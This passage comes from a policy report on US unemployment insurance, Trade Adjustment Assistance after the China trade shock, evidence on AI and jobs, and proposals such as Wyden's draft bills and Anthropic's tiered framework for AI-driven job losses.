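All nine ended, as did the other pandemic UI programmes, which cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Extended Benefits is permanent, but it pays nothing when unemployment is low. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that no state had paid it for any week of unemployment since April 2022. Congress has also made the programme stricter over time, most of all in 1980 and 1981, when it removed a national trigger and stopped counting people on extensions.

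A milder version of the objection holds. Temporary programmes often outlast their first end date, as did the 2008 programme, which was supposed to close to new claimants in March 2009. The extensions have also tended to get bigger. The weekly supplement was $25 in 2009 and $600 in 2020, and once Congress had paid the first, the second was easier to propose. Some of that growth was reasonable, because the pandemic was a much larger shock. But each programme does seem to set a precedent, even when its spending ends.

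Unemployment benefits are also relatively easy to end, because their recipients change constantly, have little money for lobbying and mostly stop needing the programme when jobs return. Powers that suit a permanent agency are harder to take back, as the renewal of the Patriot Act showed. The sponsors of the 2007 UI bill wanted lasting change and used the crisis to get it. Critics who object to crisis measures becoming permanent can fairly object to that, although each state chose whether to adopt the changes, and twelve did not.

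## Chinese import competition: a large shock without a crisis law

Competition from Chinese imports eliminated about 1.5 to 2 million US factory jobs between 2000 and 2007, according to *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025). Congress never passed an emergency law in response. An existing programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), was meant for people who lost their jobs to trade, but it reached few of them, partly because workers had to prove why they had lost their jobs.

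### What the imports did to local economies

Chinese goods made up 0.6 per cent of US spending on goods in 1991 and 4.6 per cent in 2007. Many other things changed in those years, so national figures cannot show what the imports did to jobs. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) instead compared 722 commuting zones across the mainland United States, areas where people both live and work. Zones that made furniture, shoes or toys faced far more Chinese competition than zones with other industries. The economists measured each zone's exposure as the growth in Chinese imports per worker, based on the zone's initial mix of industries.

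Imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product, which would distort the results. To isolate changes that began in China, the economists used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries. *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (2018) explains that this method is convincing if Chinese productivity rose faster in some industries than in others more or less by chance. The method would mislead if demand rose in all the rich countries at once, as it may have for building materials during the housing boom, but leaving out steel, glass and cement barely changed the result.

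The 2013 estimates imply that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade leaves a zone of 10,000 working-age adults with 77 fewer people in work than a similar zone without the extra imports. About 60 of the lost jobs are in factories. The exposed zone has 22 more unemployed people and 55 more who are neither working nor looking for work. About eight more people receive federal disability insurance. Average weekly pay is about 0.8 per cent lower, because pay falls in jobs outside manufacturing. There was no clear sign that people moved away.

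Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that the exposed places still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019. Their 2025 essay, which follows individual workers, finds more recovery in these places than among their original factory workers. By 2013, new jobs in shops, health care and schools had made up for the number of factory jobs lost, but they usually paid less and went largely to young people, women and immigrants. Few of the original factory workers switched to these jobs, and those workers became less likely to move away.

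### How reliable the totals are

The national totals are much less certain than the local losses. The 2013 paper estimated that Chinese competition had eliminated 1.53 million manufacturing jobs since 1990. MIT's *Q&A* with Autor puts the losses by 2011 at 1 million manufacturing jobs and 2.4 million jobs of all kinds. Estimates of China's share of the decline in manufacturing employment vary even more. The 2013 paper puts it at 44 per cent for 1990 to 2007 if all growth in Chinese imports is counted, but at 21 per cent if only the growth driven by changes within China is counted.

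A comparison of places shows only that exposed zones did worse than other zones. To estimate a national total, economists have to assume how imports affected the zones with little exposure, where some firms may have gained from cheaper supplies. Autor and colleagues acknowledge this problem. *Shift-Share Designs* (2018) shows that the usual margins of error can also be too narrow, because zones with similar industries tend to do well or badly together and so provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

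An essay from AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that many people misunderstand the research. It also argues against blaming American decisions in 2000 and 2001 to open trade with China, because imports had been accelerating since China's own reforms in the 1990s. Lower prices from the trade probably left Americans as a whole slightly better off, but SCCEI's *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that 6.3 per cent of the population lost income overall after allowing for the cheaper goods.

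### Proving that trade cost the job

Congress created TAA in 1962, in a law that helped President Kennedy lower tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2021) describes how the program worked in its later years. A group of workers from one firm, or their union, employer or state, sent the Labor Department a two-page petition. An investigator then decided whether trade had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs, meaning that it was an important cause but not necessarily the largest.

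Workers could qualify if competing imports had risen while their firm's sales or output fell, or if the firm had moved their work abroad. They could also qualify if their firm did enough business with another firm whose workers had qualified. Once the department approved a group, each member applied separately at a local job centre. A rejected group could ask the department to reconsider, or it could appeal to the Court of International Trade.

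Workers who qualified for TAA received generous benefits. The program paid for retraining, and workers in training could draw weekly payments equal to their unemployment benefit for up to 130 weeks, including their time on regular benefits. Participants who completed training in 2019 spent an average of 459 days on it.

But few people got that far. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, reports that officials approved none of the 26 petitions they received in the programme's first six years. Congress loosened the test in 1974, and approval rates reached 81 per cent in 1980. They fell below 15 per cent in the next two years after the Reagan administration took a harder line. From 2004 to 2006, at the height of the Chinese competition, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 started training.

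Payments from other programmes rose far more. The table gives the 2013 paper's estimates of how much yearly government payments per resident rose for each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker.

| Payment | Rise per resident |
|---|---|
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 |
| Unemployment insurance | $3.42 |
| Federal income assistance, including food aid | $7.20 |
| Disability insurance | $8.40 |
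| Social Security retirement benefits | $10.00 |
| Medical benefits | $18.27 |
| All payments to individuals | $57.73 |

Some of these estimates are imprecise, and the economists had TAA figures only by state. But the estimate for disability insurance is more than thirty times the one for TAA. Most people who go on disability insurance stay on it until they retire or die, so it was an expensive substitute for temporary help. Wage income fell by about $549 a year per working-age adult, and all the payments together replaced only a small part of that loss.

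TAA then lapsed under a sunset clause in its 2015 renewal, which excluded service workers from July 2021 and stopped all new approvals on 1 July 2022. The House twice passed bills to extend it, but neither extension became law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023). Congress had usually renewed TAA as part of a bargain over trade agreements, and Leibenluft thinks this made the programme's survival depend on disputes that had little to do with displaced workers. By the end of September 2023 the programme was serving 3,110 people (*TAA Termination Impacts*, 2024).

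### Did the help work?

Evaluations of TAA disagree, mainly because the workers who join a training programme differ from those who do not. Leibenluft describes the two most important studies. In one, from 2012, the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed workers. After four years the participants had almost caught up in pay and employment but had not made up for the wages they lost while training. Mathematica estimated the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant.

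The economist Benjamin Hyman found much better results for TAA in 2018. He used the fact that some Labor Department investigators approved far more petitions than others from the same industry, so whether a group got help depended partly on who read its petition. Workers who got TAA retraining gave up about $10,000 in pay while they trained but earned about $50,000 more over ten years. Hyman's study is the stronger one because chance partly determined who got help and because it followed workers for longer. Mathematica's study covered four years, during a deep recession, which is a short time to judge training that lasts more than a year.

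TAA also offered wage insurance to displaced workers aged 50 or over who took a job at lower pay. It paid half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Someone who had earned $50,000 and took a job at $40,000 would get $5,000 a year. Unlike ordinary unemployment benefits, wage insurance begins when the person goes back to work.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared workers who lost their jobs just after turning 50, when eligibility for wage insurance begins, with workers who lost theirs just before. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, so they checked for its effect using workers whose TAA petitions had failed. Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years, but the effect disappeared after four. Over those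 four years, eligible workers earned $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than similar ineligible workers, who earned about $69,000. They gained mostly by returning to work sooner, and their new jobs were no worse. The extra taxes and the savings on unemployment benefits more than covered the cost.

Trials abroad were less successful. In Canada researchers offered randomly chosen workers in five cities 75 per cent of the gap between their old and new pay for two years, but only if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. Few did, and the effects were modest. Germany paid older workers half the gap in the first year and 30 per cent in the second, but required them to apply before starting the new job. Telling people about the scheme hardly increased its use. Hyman and colleagues blame these conditions. They have some evidence for the Canadian case, since more than 40 per cent of the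 eligible Americans who found work took longer than 26 weeks.

The American result is promising, but it applies only to people of about 50, in a programme small enough that they were not all competing for the same vacancies. Wage insurance also did not make people more likely to change industry, although many of its supporters had hoped it would.

### Why no emergency law came

The losses were too gradual to produce a week like those of September 2008 or March 2020. Two million jobs over seven years is about 5,500 a week, which would barely show among the roughly 200,000 new unemployment claims filed in an ordinary week. Many jobs also disappeared without a layoff. For the period up to 2019, Autor and colleagues attribute 56 per cent of the decline in factory employment in exposed areas to young people who never entered the industry. These people could not file a claim or join a TAA petition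 over a job they had never held.

The national unemployment rate also didn't reflect much of the damage. It was 4.4 per cent in March 2007, after years of rising imports. About three-quarters of the fall in employment in exposed places came from people leaving the labour force, whom the unemployment rate doesn't count. A trigger based on that rate would have missed them, but one based on the share of local adults in work might have caught them.

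The losses were also local, while nearly every voter benefited from cheap goods. Local losses can still bring quick help, as they did for the car makers in 2008, but the car makers were a few large companies that all needed money in the same month. Displaced workers are hard to organise, and Leibenluft notes that unions preferred to fight the imports and dismissed TAA as "burial insurance".

One case is too few to separate these reasons. The slow pace probably mattered most, because even a perfect measure of joblessness would have risen only gradually.

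TAA's largest expansion since the 1970s came from the stimulus law of February 2009, which responded to the recession rather than to Chinese imports. By then China had been in the World Trade Organization for more than seven years. The law, which also carried the 2007 unemployment insurance reforms, opened TAA to service workers and created the version of wage insurance that Hyman and colleagues studied. In fiscal year 2010 the Labor Department approved about 280,000 workers for TAA, the most since 1980. The angrier political response came at elections, where areas exposed to Chinese imports became more likely to choose politicians from the right wing of the Republican party.

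### Paying for the cause or for the loss

TAA's record is a strong argument against making benefits depend on why a job disappeared. The test delayed help by months or years, even for workers who eventually passed it. Similar workers also got different decisions depending on the investigator and the administration. Leibenluft thinks officials spent too much effort screening out ineligible workers and too little enrolling eligible ones.

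Proving that AI caused a layoff would probably be harder than proving that trade did. Customs agencies record imports, and a factory's move to Mexico can be documented. A company that cuts its support staff may have bought new software, lost customers and hired too many people the year before, and any of these could explain the cuts. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* says employers already blame AI for layoffs whether or not the evidence supports the claim. If benefits depended on AI being the cause, workers would have a reason to blame it too.

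Some proposals would still require such a link. Curnin, Heintze and Johnson (2021) proposed extending TAA to jobs lost to AI and robotics, and Horwitz and Moller's *AI Disruption Plan* (2026) proposes wage insurance for older workers whose pay falls "due to AI disruption". There is a reasonable case for targeting, because it limits the cost and because people whose whole occupation is shrinking may need more help than others. But it could also give more help to a well-paid professional replaced by AI than to a cleaner who lost a job for another reason.

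Leibenluft would improve support for all displaced workers and add extra help for those with unusual losses, with automatic eligibility for people in high-risk occupations. President Nixon similarly proposed in 1973 to phase out TAA and pay better unemployment benefits to everyone. Another option is to base aid on the size of a worker's loss. Officials can calculate wage insurance from just the old and new wages, without deciding what caused the layoff. It might not pay for itself if it covered everyone who took a pay cut, because some of them would have gone back to work just as quickly without it.

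## How an AI shock would differ from 2008 and 2020

In September 2008 and March 2020, few people in Congress doubted that something had gone badly wrong. If AI were starting to displace workers, the official figures could stay as confusing for years as they were in November 2026. US employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent because about 178,000 people left the labour force. Economists' reactions ranged from "awesomely strong" to "shockingly weak" (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

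### The evidence on AI and jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from a Stanford University paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses ADP payroll records up to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help automate.

They found no widespread job loss. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it grew by about 4 per cent.

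Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. If employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace with the rest, it would have reached 110 per cent of its starting level instead of 89 per cent, a shortfall of 19 per cent. A year earlier the shortfall was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

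The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Both facts point towards AI as a cause, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown this. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, some of it predates ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys.

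An occupation's exposure is also a rough guide to what will happen to any particular job. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, was a junior staff member there in the 1990s. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), he estimates that AI could now do 95 per cent of that job. He thinks junior staff at the National Economic Council, which hires similar people, are probably safer because they spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions.

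Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off staff find work, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, down 41 per cent from a year earlier (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). More than half of that fall came from government, which had announced unusually large cuts in 2025. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the 2026 cuts, or 21 per cent (the Chinese financial site 中财网, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026), up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report*, 2025). AI's share reached 28 per cent in November, and the firm's Andy Challenger said that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing it too (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

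This count can overstate or understate AI's effect on employment. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, warns that the count does not separate layoffs planned for soon from those planned for later. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Companies may also blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales because it is a more flattering explanation. But the count leaves out everyone whom employers decided not to hire. The total is small in any case, with fewer cuts blamed on AI in eleven months than new unemployment claims in one ordinary week before the pandemic.

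Official statistics also have gaps. The unemployment rate leaves out people who stop looking for work, and the labour force shrank by 1 million over the past year. Retirement and lower immigration can cause such a decline even without AI. At a Senate hearing in July, reported in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), the economist Liya Palagashvili asked lawmakers to add occupations to the wage records that employers file, so that officials could see which jobs were growing or shrinking.

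### The case that no special shock is coming

Many economists looking at these figures expect nothing like 2020. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thinks the United States is at or near full employment and employers are struggling to find workers. If he is right, AI could relieve a labour shortage. Investment in AI is also creating work, with manufacturers adding 13,000 jobs in November and construction firms adding 8,000. Palagashvili told senators that there was no sign yet of broad job losses from AI. Ken Clark, who runs a workforce group in Indianapolis, said AI was "reshaping far more jobs than it's replacing".

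History gives some support to this view. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, cite research showing that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, even as many important technologies arrived. AI might replace older sources of growth as they fade, or public resistance might slow its spread. The Congressional Budget Office expects AI to add only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade.

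Even a large number of lost jobs need not overwhelm the unemployment insurance system if the losses are spread out. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate long sceptical of claims about AI, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI could definitely do 10 per cent of jobs within ten years. In a labour force of about 170 million, that is 17 million jobs, or an average of 1.7 million a year. Before the pandemic, Americans filed about 11 million new unemployment claims a year, so claims would rise by only about 15 per cent even if all of those jobs ended in layoffs.

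This view fits the national data better than predictions of imminent mass unemployment. Its main weakness is that the data describe what employers did with earlier AI systems, and firms take time to reorganise. Acemoglu said the acceleration in AI around the start of 2026 had surprised him, and he thinks losing 10 per cent of jobs would be hugely disruptive. Each year's losses would roughly equal the factory jobs lost to Chinese imports over seven years. Furman accepts that the outcome is uncertain but worries that "unrealistic denials of risks" will stop people dealing with the problems already visible in parts of the job market.

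### Four scenarios, and why pace matters

Dynan and colleagues estimated how four scenarios would affect the federal budget over 30 years if Congress changed nothing. They do not say how likely each scenario is. The table shows changes from what would otherwise happen, and "productivity" means output from a given amount of labour and equipment.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Effect on work | Who gets the extra income | Fall in federal debt after 30 years |
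|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39% of GDP |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 49% of GDP |
| Jobs go and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | Unemployment up 1 point, share of adults in the labour force down 1 point | The richest fifth | 49% of GDP |
| Permanent displacement | 1 point | Unemployment up 2 points, share of adults in the labour force down 4 points | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 49% of GDP |

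In the third scenario, about 3 million people are out of work because of AI at any one time. In the fourth, the number of workers falls by 6 per cent, while national output ends up 35 per cent higher than it would have been.

Faster growth would slow the rise in federal debt but not reverse it. Debt is now 101 per cent of GDP and would reach 175 per cent in 30 years without the extra growth. A reduction of 49 points would bring that down to 126 per cent. The fourth scenario has twice the growth of the third but no more debt reduction, because the gains go to capital, which the government taxes more lightly than wages. Much of the improvement also depends on benefits and public services growing more slowly than national income, which Congress has rarely allowed for long.

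The job losses in these scenarios build up over ten to thirty years. Dynan and colleagues think the pace would be crucial. Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people, and 4,000 of them retire or leave it each year. If AI removes 40,000 of the jobs over ten years, employers can shrink by not replacing the people who leave. If it removes 40,000 in a single year, they have to lay off 36,000 people. Only the faster loss would fill unemployment offices within months, and only it is likely to produce crisis legislation.

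The slow version still does harm, because thousands of young people who would have entered the occupation have to find something else. The Stanford data show a similar pattern. Unemployment insurance does little for these young people, because many have not worked long enough to qualify.

### Conditions that Congress has not faced before

A gradual shock has no obvious starting date. If the Stanford gap is the start of one, the enactment lag is already about four years, counting from the release of ChatGPT. Unemployment has been too low during that time to trigger Extended Benefits.

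Output may also keep growing while jobs disappear. Andrew Husby, an economist at the bank BNP Paribas, described November's figures as a "new normal" of slow job growth, with productivity making up more of the difference. In 2008 and 2020 companies and workers were in trouble together, so Congress could help both and present the law as a rescue of the whole economy. If AI raised profits while cutting jobs, share prices might not fall. There would be plenty of income to compensate workers, but Congress would have to tax it or borrow.

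The federal government would find it harder to borrow than it did in 2008 or 2020. Federal debt was about 35 per cent of GDP in 2007 and a little under 80 per cent in 2019. Inflation is now 3.7 per cent, and Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) reports that economists expected interest rates to rise, whereas the Federal Reserve cut them in both earlier crises. Debt alone would probably not stop an emergency law, since Congress added about $2.4 trillion to the debt within weeks in 2020, but it would be a much stronger argument against lasting support for people whose jobs are permanently lost.

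Members would also disagree about the cause. In April 2020, the pandemic was clearly the reason restaurants were empty. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the latest weak hiring to interest rates and inflation, and an opponent of an AI relief bill could cite the same causes.

The companies with most to gain from AI would need a deal with Congress less than the banks did in 2008, when the banks accepted conditions in return for public money. AI companies whose products were replacing workers would not need a relief law, and might oppose one that taxed them. Only a crash in AI investment would put them in the banks' position. Dynan and colleagues warn that if income shifts heavily towards capital, waiting for proof before acting could rule out some policies altogether, because the people who gain will have become more powerful.

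### Money, opinion and the warnings of September 2026

The AI industry already has political influence. Greg Casar, who chairs the House's progressive Democrats, said in July that "we absolutely cannot let the AI money silence us". Guggenheim took this as a reference to pro-industry super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. But people in the industry want different things. Also in July, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, joined more than 200 economists and researchers in a statement urging action on AI's economic effects. Guggenheim expects newly rich employees of Anthropic and OpenAI to fund policy work as well, and some may push for tighter rules.

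Voters are uneasy but have not settled on a remedy. Dynan and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In another survey that year, 12,000 people imagined a future in which machines did almost all paid work. For income, 39 per cent preferred a guaranteed public job, 31 per cent a monthly payment to every adult, and 6 per cent no general help. These answers are about a distant future, so they are weak evidence of what people would support in a sudden wave of layoffs.

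On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes dozens of members, mostly Democrats, calling for urgent action within days. Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill requiring a "kill switch" in AI systems, Bernie Sanders and Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee, but none of these proposals would replace the wages of workers who lose their jobs.

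The Republican leaders of Congress showed little urgency. The House had four working days left before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres, with no sign of anything broader. Paulson and Bernanke also warned of disaster in 2008, but they brought a specific bill and spoke while markets were falling, whereas Coxon brought no specific bill and markets were not falling.

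Many Democrats talked of acting in 2027 if they won a majority. In July a senior Democratic aide had explained why the party was holding back its text for a law on the most advanced AI systems, asking "Why negotiate with yourselves" before knowing who would sit in the next Congress. In September 2008, by contrast, Democratic leaders negotiated the bank rescue with Paulson weeks before an election they expected to win.

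### How legislators talk about AI and work

Politicians elsewhere have not shown much interest in compensating workers either. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the US House, between January 2023 and April 2026, and found 5,317 about AI and work. They used a language model to classify each speaker's fears, hopes and proposals, and its classifications mostly agreed with 728 made by humans.

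| Response | Share of all responses mentioned |
|---|---|
| Promoting AI through investment and adoption | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting it | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, such as benefits or shorter working hours | 2.3% |

Lost jobs and insecure incomes make up 53 per cent of the threats that speakers describe. But those who see a threat mostly call for regulation, and the largest share of those calls concerns copyright and creative work. Radical-left parties are the most worried, and about nine in ten of their speeches that take a clear view describe AI as a threat to work. Radical-right parties, which often do well among workers exposed to automation, stress opportunity, much as mainstream conservatives do. Parties in government are somewhat keener on AI than parties in opposition, so the politicians with the most power to prepare a relief law may be less inclined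 to do so.

Speeches made before a crisis are a weak guide to what legislators will do during one. Chueri and Törnberg accept that visible job losses could make compensation a priority, as they did in the United States in March 2020.

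## Plans and bills for AI job losses

If visible job losses made compensation a priority, Congress would already have one long draft bill to work from. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released a draft that would raise unemployment benefits, extend them automatically when unemployment is high, and pay people whom unemployment insurance (UI) now leaves out. Four months earlier, Anthropic published a plan that covers much worse scenarios but contains no legal text. Other members of Congress have proposed training schemes, better data, a trust fund and guaranteed jobs. Any of these bills not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

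### Wyden's 2025 bill

The draft builds on the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Wyden and six colleagues introduced in July 2025. Much of that bill would repair Extended Benefits, the standby programme created in 1970. The number of extra weeks would depend on the three-month average unemployment rate in the state or the whole country. The last column assumes 26 weeks of regular benefits, which the bill would make the minimum in every state.

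| Unemployment rate | Extra weeks | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13 | 39 |
| 6.5% | 26 | 52 |
| 7.5% | 39 | 65 |
| 8.5% | 52 | 78 |

Every state would also get 13 extra weeks of benefits if the three-month average of the national unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its lowest level of the past year. This trigger is essentially the Sahm rule. The extra weeks would continue until the average had fallen for two months in a row, was below 5.5 per cent, and was less than 1.5 points above its level when they began. If unemployment had risen by half a point and passed 5.5 per cent, the first 13 weeks would become 26.

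The half-point trigger would start benefits early, but it is an odd choice for adding weeks of benefits, because few people have used up their regular benefits at the start of a recession.

The other changes to Extended Benefits are easier to defend. The federal government would pay the full cost, so states would have less reason to avoid the programme. The bill would drop the look-back to earlier years and count people on extended benefits in the insured unemployment rate, which would fix the two flaws that have caused the programme to switch off too soon. People already receiving extended benefits when their state's programme switched off could keep drawing their remaining weeks for up to six months.

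Regular benefits would rise too. The *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (U.S. Senate, 2025) explains that states would have to replace 75 per cent of a worker's earlier wages, up to a cap of at least two-thirds of the state's average wage. If that average were $1,200 a week and the state used the lowest allowed cap, $800, a worker who earned $1,000 a week would get $750, and one who earned $2,000 would get $800, or 40 per cent. The well-paid office workers whose tasks AI may take over first would therefore still lose a large part of their income.

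Under Wyden's plan, businesses would lose their credit against federal unemployment tax if their state did not meet the new standards. This would put much more pressure on states than the one-off payments of 2009, which twelve states turned down. It is also more likely to provoke conflict with state governments, which would have to fund higher regular benefits.

The bill also contains a federally funded jobseeker's allowance of $250 a week for people who are looking for work but get little or no UI, including the self-employed and people entering the job market. Most could draw it for 26 weeks, or longer when unemployment was high. This part of the bill best fits the evidence on AI so far, because it would help young people who cannot find a first job. A graduate who searched for six months without finding a job would receive $6,500.

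When unemployment passed 7.5 per cent, people with documented self-employment could claim a top-up that brought their allowance to about 75 per cent of past earnings. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which Congress created in 2020, was similar but did not at first require documents.

### What the 2026 draft adds

The *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) keeps the main parts of the earlier bill and adds "transition wages" for people who retrain after losing work to AI. It would also pilot a scholarship scheme and change how unemployment benefits count towards the earned income credit, a tax credit for low-paid workers. States would have to meet the new standards for regular benefits by January 2028 at the latest, a year later than in the 2025 bill.

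Press reports may understate how long benefits would last. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes the bill as doubling benefits to 52 weeks, and Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, says this would happen at 8.5 per cent unemployment. In the 2025 bill, however, that rate adds 52 weeks to the regular 26. Blake also reports that transition wages could last up to 26 weeks and that income support could continue for up to two years while people retrain. These figures are consistent if the 52 weeks are extra, because 26 regular weeks, 52 extra weeks and 26 weeks of transition wages total 104 weeks, or two years.

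The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) pairs the draft with another on data centres, the large computing sites that run AI. Operators would pay a new excise tax, meant to fund help for workers, and lose several tax breaks, including credits for research and faster write-offs for new equipment. The tax would raise more as companies used more AI, which suits a gradual loss of jobs. It would be a poor source of money after an investment crash, when operators might be closing sites.

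Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader, is a co-sponsor of the draft, along with Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren. Schumer and Wyden both negotiated the CARES Act, so if an AI shock came soon, two likely negotiators would already have agreed on a text. But the draft had no Republican sponsor, and Blake thought it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Finance Committee.

### Who would send the money

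State unemployment offices would deliver most of this, but neither bill has a section on their computers or staffing. That is a serious gap, because in 2020 the offices delayed help much longer than Congress did. Both bills have an emergency provision that could run into the same problem. The 2025 version would raise benefits to 100 per cent of former wages during a public health emergency or other declared disaster. In March 2020, Congress settled for a flat $600 because state computers could not do that kind of wage-based calculation.

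The bills would still help with delivery, because a permanent rule gives states time to write and test their software before a surge of claims, whereas the CARES Act gave them none. With the jobseeker's allowance, states could also learn to check self-employed people's claims while there were few to process. But in 2023 Congress halved the last large fund for improving the system, so states might lack the money for this work.

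In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, the political scientist Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes that trade unions run a new system of unemployment benefits and retraining, partly to bring more workers into contact with unions. Unions might well be better than a state office at reaching people who do not know they qualify. But he notes that union membership is at a historic low, so in most workplaces unions would have to build the service from very little. If a shock came next year, this looks slower than repairing the existing state offices.

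### Anthropic's three tiers

In its economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) sorts measures by how bad unemployment gets:

| Tier | Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer UI with automatic triggers, aid for the hardest-hit industries, monthly payments for people whose UI has run out |
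| 3 | Above past peaks | Longer and broader income support, new taxes, possibly a universal basic income or public investment funds |

The federal government now opens investment accounts for newborns, and the proposal would extend them to young adults and workers in occupations exposed to AI. Holders could spend the money on retraining or moving. Anthropic accepts that the accounts would not cushion job losses soon, because they need years to grow. Another Tier 1 measure, easing licensing rules, would cost little and might help sooner. About 24 per cent of American workers hold a licence or certificate, and someone leaving an office job may need one to enter a new occupation.

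In Tier 2, the monthly payments would also go to new workers who had searched for some time without finding a job. People who took work in fields with shortages, such as health care and teaching, would get more. At this level of unemployment, Anthropic would also support regulations and incentives to slow the replacement of workers, if they applied to every firm. A company that held back alone would lose business to the rest.

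Tier 3 covers an economy with record output in which many people have been out of work for years. Benefits would gradually move towards the same amount for everyone, since it gets harder to justify paying people based on what they earned in a job they lost long ago. Governments would need other revenue because they tax wages more heavily than capital. Anthropic lists higher taxes on capital gains, taxes on consumption and levies on AI use, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for this tier.

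The framework's most useful recommendations are the preparations to make before any of the tiers. It recommends a small government unit to track AI's effects, test whether institutions could cope, and flag the signs that should trigger a response. AI companies and their customers would report how they use AI and what happens to their workforces. The framework also calls for new state UI systems that could change payments quickly and check identities across state lines. These measures would shorten the delivery lag, which Wyden's bills mostly do not address.

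As a crisis plan, though, the framework has the same weakness as the Treasury's 2008 "Break the Glass" memo, which listed concepts and left Congress to write the law. It doesn't specify the size of the monthly payments, a budget, or an agency to run them. Its recommendations are also based on AI that existed in June 2026 or was expected within about a year, so parts could be out of date by mid-2027.

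Anthropic has an interest in the subject because it sells the technology that might replace people, and some of its proposals would benefit it directly. Tax credits for firms that keep staff while adopting AI would subsidise its customers, and accounts holding shares in AI companies would give millions of voters a reason to want those companies to do well. Anthropic includes levies on AI use only in its worst tier, as one option among several, whereas Wyden would tax data centres straight away.

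Other parts of the plan run against Anthropic's interest. The company asks the government to require reports from AI companies, including itself, and suggests taxes on its own product. It also acknowledges that retraining may not be enough to restore full employment. It is probably best to judge each measure by outside evidence. That evidence is fairly good for wage insurance and better UI triggers. It is weaker for the retention credits, which Anthropic itself warns can support unproductive firms and attract fraud.

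### How late the thresholds would be

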